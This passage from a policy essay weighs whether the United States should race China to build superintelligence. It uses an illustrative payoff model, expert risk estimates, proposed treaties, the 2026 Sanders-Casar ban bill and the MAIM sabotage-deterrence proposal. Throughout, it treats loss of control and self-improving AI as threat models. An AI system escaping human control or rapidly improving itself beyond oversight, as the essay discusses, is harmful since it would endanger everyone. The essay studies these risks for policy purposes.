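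Barnett and Scher's ratings fit the weaker claim better than the stronger one. If an American project were certain to kill everyone, there would be little point in rating the risk that it would lead to dictatorship. They call loss of control the "default" outcome of building superintelligence soon, which leaves some room for exceptions. They also list questions that could help an American project go better, including one the Commission could have asked too: how the project could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous.

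### Verification and Chinese consent

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a sample treaty that the United States and China would lead. Signatories would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance. The paper concedes that the agreement would affect America's technological lead and be costly for industry and financial markets, and that inspections might leak sensitive information, but it argues that racing would be worse.

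Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of power, which are hard to hide from inspectors. But if researchers find more efficient methods, a smaller and less conspicuous data center could do the same job. This is why MIRI also wants to restrict research. Research is far harder to inspect than chips, because inspectors cannot tell what a few dozen mathematicians are thinking about.

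Aschenbrenner objected that either side could gain everything by secretly breaking a treaty. This is a good objection if the cheater would control the superintelligence it built. If both governments believed that the superintelligence would kill them too, neither would have much reason to cheat. The treaty would therefore be fairly stable between governments that accepted the strong claim. It would be much less stable between governments that put the risk at 10 or 20 percent, and they would need very good inspections.

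Tegmark pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated nuclear disarmament without trusting each other, because each knew that attacking the other would be suicide. The parallel is encouraging but imperfect, because everyone had seen what a nuclear weapon does, while the danger of superintelligence is still a prediction. Both countries also kept thousands of warheads to deter cheating, whereas a halt would leave neither side with a superintelligence to use as a deterrent.

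Two Chinese experts on the April panel were open to cooperation, though neither spoke for the Chinese government. Xue Lan, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, called the idea of a race between the two countries inaccurate and said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Zeng, a member of the same committee, had signed a statement with Tegmark and Xue calling for a stop to superintelligence. Xue also said China's approach to regulation balances innovation and safety, and avoids heavy punishment except where the danger to the public is clear. A government that regulates this way might sign an agreement on safety standards long before it accepted a halt.

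Krueger answered the question "what about China?" by saying that the United States had never gone to other governments, told them that AI could kill everyone and proposed to stop. He is right that an assumed refusal is weak evidence against a treaty, but the absence of a refusal is not evidence that China would agree.

American consent may be just as hard to get. Treasury Secretary Bessent criticized Sanders for inviting foreigners to the panel and wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another nation set the global standard, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. In September 2026, the week of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quoted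 him as saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

### Readers in national security

The book's promoters sought support from people whose work concerns the risks posed by China. Soares lists seven endorsements in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement. Six are from people with a background in defense, diplomacy or homeland security, and the seventh is from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

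Jon Wolfsthal, who advised a president on national security, accepts much of the argument, calling it a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary of homeland security, says only that the issue is very serious and demands attention.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book despite doubting its conclusion. He is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but adds that his skepticism may reflect a failure of imagination. He thinks the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration because AI is advancing so fast. His position is much closer to the weaker claim, which even a small chance of extinction could justify.

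These endorsements are weak evidence of what national-security officials think, because publishers print only favorable ones. None of the seven mentions China or addresses the book's most distinctive message for these officials, which is that it does not matter which country builds superintelligence.

Soares also argues that people who fear extinction should say so openly instead of talking about job losses or terrorists using chatbots. He has met a number of elected officials since mid-2023, and he describes a dinner where guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and a sitting official replied that his own fears were far worse. The official worried that within three years AIs might improve themselves into a superintelligence that wipes out humanity.

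Soares takes this as a sign that euphemisms are unnecessary. It could equally show why officials use them, since this official spoke at a private dinner and Soares does not name him. If several officials privately hold such views, disbelief is a less likely explanation for the absence of those views from public documents.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The nearest thing to the book's proposal in Congress is the bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, unveiled on 23 September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, explain that it would:

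- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules
- make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, with export controls as one of the tools
- punish people who break the ban with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with the "corporate death penalty", which generally means dissolving them

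The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include any AI that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, so the bill would ban the technology the Commission wanted Congress to fund. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

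Sanders and Casar's bill clearly belongs in the "acted on" grade of the four-grade scale. It goes further than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, whose penalties apply to deployment, because it would also forbid anyone to develop, possess or fund a banned system, or to use it inside a company.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves describe existing models as able to do this and to hack into computers, another of the traits. The bill would therefore outlaw some of the systems that leading companies now use. Reason also objects that the bill would punish people for what an AI could do rather than for harm it has done, and that it covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The drafting problem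 is real, but anyone who believes there is no second chance has to ban systems before they do harm.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called the ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical advances and lower costs for families. Some allies also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". But some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

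The sponsors rely on part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The sponsors' announcement says that AI companies admit they do not fully understand their technology and that it is escaping their control. It does not mention China. Sanders came closest to saying that it does not matter which country builds superintelligence at the April panel, where he said that losing control of AI was "not a good thing for China" or for the United States or any other country. This means that everyone would suffer if control failed, but Sanders did not say that it must fail.

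By December, Sanders was arguing from precaution. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he acknowledged in a Senate speech that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He also objects to AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, including jobs, privacy and the power of what he calls "Big Tech oligarchs", so a senator could vote for his bill even if they thought the book's title was probably wrong.

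Unlike the book's proposal, the bill would pause advanced AI in the United States first and seek agreements with other countries afterward. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international deal. By the book's reasoning, they have a point, because a superintelligence built in China would kill Americans too. An American pause alone would delay the danger, perhaps for longer than it first appears if Chinese developers depend on American work, but it would not remove it.

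The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress that ends in January 2027. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) says Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again that month. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Casar has meanwhile suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, the process most likely to make AI progress too fast for people to learn from their mistakes. It would leave most AI development legal, and Casar thinks some Republicans might support it.

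## How likely loss of control must be before winning stops being worth it

Someone can prefer American to Chinese control of superintelligence and still fear that neither country will control it. Whether that person should want America to race depends on how likely loss of control is and how much racing increases that likelihood. A small model helps separate these two factors. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

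### An illustrative model

Suppose an American official scores the possible outcomes like this:

- America wins and controls the superintelligence: 1
- The rival wins and controls it: r, here 0.3
- Nobody controls it: 0
- Every country stops under an enforced halt: h, here 0.5, because a halt avoids the disaster but gives up the benefits

Let p be the chance that nobody controls the superintelligence, and w the chance that America wins if somebody does. Any policy short of a halt is then worth

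(1 − p) × (w + (1 − w) × r)

Suppose racing gives America an 80 percent chance of winning, and slowing down alone gives it 50 percent. If somebody stays in control, racing is worth 0.86 on average and slowing 0.65. Multiplying by the chance that somebody does stay in control gives these values:

| Chance of losing control | Racing | Slowing alone | Halt | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% if racing, 10% if slowing | 0.688 | 0.585 | 0.5 | Racing |
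| 50% if racing, 30% if slowing | 0.430 | 0.455 | 0.5 | Halt |
| 95% either way | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.5 | Halt |

Slowing is the better choice for the official if the chance of staying in control while racing is less than about 76 percent of the chance while slowing (0.65 divided by 0.86). For example, if slowing carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, racing is better as long as its risk is below about 32 percent. Racing can be the right choice even if it triples the risk, provided the risk starts low.

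Racing is better than a halt if the risk of losing control is below about 42 percent, while slowing alone is better than a halt only if the risk is below about 23 percent.

An American victory is worth 0.7 more than a rival's, but only if the winner stays in control. If p is the probability of losing control, the expected advantage of an American victory is 0.7 × (1 − p), or 0.56 at a 20 percent risk and 0.035 at 95 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence is strictly true only if loss of control is certain, but at 95 percent it is close enough for most purposes.

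The first two rows assume that loss of control is less likely if the United States slows down alone. But a rival that kept racing might lose control of its own superintelligence. If that made the risk the same under both policies, racing would be better than slowing at any risk below 100 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) answer this objection in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that no country is certain to race regardless of what others do, and that American restraint would make a rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless.

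### Estimates of the risk

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent across 1,321 answers. The answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

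The mean is the better figure for this model because a policy's value falls linearly as the risk rises. A 10 percent chance that disaster is certain therefore counts the same as a known 10 percent risk of disaster. At 16 percent, racing would have a much higher value than a halt.

But these researchers were not estimating p, because the survey question does not assume that anyone builds superintelligence. A researcher who thought there was an even chance that someone would, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if they did, would have answered 5 percent. On the other hand, the question also covers disasters that people cause with AI on purpose. A variant quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is closer to p, because it assumes AI that outperforms people at every task. Asked that variant, 38 percent of respondents gave at least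 a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four wordings got similar answers, with medians of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other. One odd phrase is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although all four asked about extinction or something like it.

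*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quote estimates from well-known people in the field, but each estimate is of something slightly different.

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | AI turns out catastrophic |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization |
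| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Only Irving's and Williams's figures are clearly above 42 percent, the risk above which the halt scores higher than racing. The other three don't necessarily favor a race. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, and anyone who scored a halt higher than 0.5 would prefer it even if the risk were much lower.

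Some other figures are less useful than they look. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The middle 90 percent of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same writing. Attendees at a public Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, but they were a self-selected group.

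In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. In mid-2026, the median expert put the probability at 62 percent. A criminal using an obedient AI could cause such an event, so the figure is a poor measure of loss-of-control risk.

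Nearly all of these estimates omit what a policymaker most needs to know, which is how much a race adds to the risk. The surveys cover only how large the risk is, so they cannot settle the choice between racing and slowing down. Williams's figure comes closest, since it applies only if nobody regulates or slows down.

### How well a halt holds, and how bad defeat would be

The table's scores for a halt assume that the halt holds. If a failed halt were as bad as losing control, a halt with a 70 percent chance of holding would score only 0.35. In the second row, that would be worse than both racing and slowing, and a halt would need a 91 percent chance of holding to beat them both. In the third row, a 9 percent chance would be enough.

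This is too harsh, because a halt that collapsed would restart the race rather than end the world. If the race restarted on the same terms, the attempt would have done no harm, and trying a halt would still be better than racing whenever a halt that held, worth 0.5, would be. It is more worrying if the rival has cheated and got ahead. If America's chance of winning were then only 20 percent, with a 50 percent risk of losing control, the failed halt would be worth 0.22. In the second row, a halt would then need a 75 percent chance of holding to beat racing, and 84 percent to beat slowing. That is a demanding standard for a treaty, which is why the plans for a halt emphasize inspections so heavily.

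The score for a rival's victory matters just as much. If the official scores it at 0, as bad as extinction, racing beats slowing in the first two rows, though the halt still scores highest in the second. At 0.8, slowing alone is best in both rows, at 0.810 and 0.630, because losing the race lowers the score so little.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, on the fear that an atomic bomb might burn the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton put the acceptable risk at three in a million, a threshold that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also cites. That paper warns that officials in an AI race might instead tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, on the Cold War principle of "better dead than Red".

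A limit as low as Compton's makes sense to someone who cares mainly about all the people who could still be born. They might score a rival's victory at 0.99, because they consider almost any future better than none. Racing would then beat slowing only if it reduced the chance of staying in control by less than about 0.3 percent. One objection is that a dictatorship armed with superintelligence might never end, as Aschenbrenner fears, in which case future generations would suffer under it too.

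### Why the reason to race also makes racing dangerous

In the model so far, the size of the prize and the size of the risk are separate. Katzke, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, at Oxford, argue that the two are linked. They start by granting that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

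To be decisive, the system would have to defeat every army and every rival AI, including AIs only slightly behind it. This is likely only if AI improves extremely fast around that point, which would leave developers very little time to keep it under control, as Alexander had also argued. Katzke and Futerman add that losing control of such a system would be worse, since a system able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's.

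They think the assumption makes war more likely too. China would have good reason to attack American data centers before the system was finished. America could avoid this danger in three ways, and each has a drawback:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no reason to race.
- America might hide its project, but China could watch its power use and supply chains.
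- China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

In the table's first row, racing would lose its advantage over slowing if it had a 15 percent chance of causing a war as bad as losing control.

An American victory might be worth less than 1, because the few people who control the system could also dominate other Americans. If one American victory in four ended in a dictatorship at home, and that outcome scored 0.3, racing would beat the halt only if the risk of losing control were below about 31 percent.

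The argument about speed is convincing but limited. A supporter of the race who expects an overwhelming advantage should also explain why the risk would stay small. But Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and later conclude that the probability is high. Their reasoning shows only that the probability is higher than it would be without a decisive advantage. Racing would still be best with the scores used here if the probability rose from 1 percent to 5 percent.

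A country might also win by pulling ahead gradually, which would leave more time for safety. The paper calls this unlikely because rivals would notice the country's growing lead and steal the technology or attack.

Another researcher at Convergence Analysis, Mateusz, doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not impose its will on them. If the winner could not dominate the loser, coming second would be less terrible, which in the model means a higher r and a weaker case for racing. An AI could still be powerful enough to wreck civilization even if it could not give either side a usable victory.

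### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many supporters of the race think America has no choice. They believe America and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In that situation, either country would gain by breaking a treaty not to race, as Aschenbrenner feared.

Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma instead. Each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the country that held back gets 0. (They appear to have printed the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make holding back best in every case.)

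With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. On this view, inspections need not be perfect. They only have to keep each side confident enough that the other is holding back, and the confidence required falls as the race becomes more dangerous.

The result in this example depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each government would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back.

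The illustrative model can show when each description fits. In this version, both governments have the original scores. A country racing alone is sure to finish first, and if both race, each has an even chance. For simplicity, the risk of losing control is the same whoever races.

| Risk of losing control | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
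| 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.24 | Both prefer a race to a halt |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 | Trust dilemma |

The prisoner's dilemma begins when the risk of losing control reaches about 23 percent, and it becomes a trust dilemma at 50 percent. At a 70 percent risk, a government should hold back if it is more than about 34 percent confident that the other side will. At a 95 percent risk, about 4 percent confidence is enough. If both governments scored a halt at 0.9, the trust dilemma would begin at a 10 percent risk. People may therefore disagree about whether a treaty could work because they disagree about the risk, or about how bad life without superintelligence would be.

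Whether leaders race depends on how likely they believe loss of control is. If the true risk were 70 percent but both presidents thought it was 20 percent, they would race. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed, but little in the Commission's report or the Action Plan suggests that their drafters had weighed this risk.

They also give an example that weakens their argument. An American government thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as extinction, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only by bringing the chance that China builds one below 10 percent, so it may require considerable trust after all.

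Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They point out that racing is then no longer always the better choice. With these numbers, though, it is still better if the rival races and equally good if the rival holds back. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race, so they need their further argument that restraint and cooperation can change what the rival does.

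### Defeat, war and loss of control

In October 2026, the same two philosophers and a colleague published *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which warns that America could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that everyone could lose control of the AI. They think China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, and that an American sprint could change that.

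The model supports their worry about provoking China. If an American sprint led to a Chinese one and cut America's chance of winning from 80 to 60 percent, racing would be worth 0.576 in the first row of the original table, where it had looked best. That is slightly less than the value of slowing. But their evidence about China comes mostly from China's public statements and actions, so, like Lovely's, it could miss a secret program.

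They are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war. Leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to attack a nuclear power to prevent it, though they are also unlikely to take much care to keep it under control. The risk of war would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan and its chip factories could also increase the risk.

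Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead would give America time to work on safety. They reply that America would have to get superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and would then have to want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. This is a fair criticism of one government, but a later president could have other priorities.

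They doubt that a ban could last, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in sharing alignment research, since no country wants its rival to lose control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

In the model, sharing such research lowers the risk without giving up the race. If it cut the risk of racing from 50 percent to 30 percent, racing would be worth 0.602, more than the halt. But unlike a lock on a missile, which doesn't increase the missile's range, a method that makes AI do what its owner wants also makes it more useful to a rival's army or secret police. Sharing the method would also help only if the rival used it, which it might not do if that slowed it down.

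### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is an AI entrepreneur. They reject both a Manhattan Project for AI and a voluntary moratorium. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into total dominance. It would act secretly at first, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centers. If every power expected this, none would try to gain such dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

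The main attraction of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it does not depend on trust. At a 40 percent risk of losing control, a country gains by racing alone, because its expected payoff is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for holding back. If sabotage would reduce that payoff to 0.40 because the country's investment would be wasted, the country should hold back when the chance of successful sabotage is above one half.

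Researchers at RAND, a think tank, objected that a country loses about as much when its project is sabotaged as when it gives the project up voluntarily. In the model, sabotage would then leave it with 0.50, and racing would always be worth a try. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it fails to deter. A determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. This is a good reply, but on this account the threat would slow the race rather than stop it.

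Critics also asked what exactly would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his coauthors propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AIs design their successors without people. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections say this would take months to years, and that vague red lines can work. For example, American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to justify a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

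The comparison is imperfect, because everyone would notice a national blackout. A company could move from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research without any visible change to its buildings, so rivals would depend on spies or inspectors to find out.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that cyberattacks could stop working, because AI could help companies find and fix the flaws that foreign hackers rely on. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was close to superintelligence might fire them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but a policy of preparing to attack data centers could still make a mistake more likely.

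Deterrence would also weaken over time, because more efficient algorithms would leave saboteurs fewer large targets. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last only some years, until countries can replace it with an arrangement they can verify.
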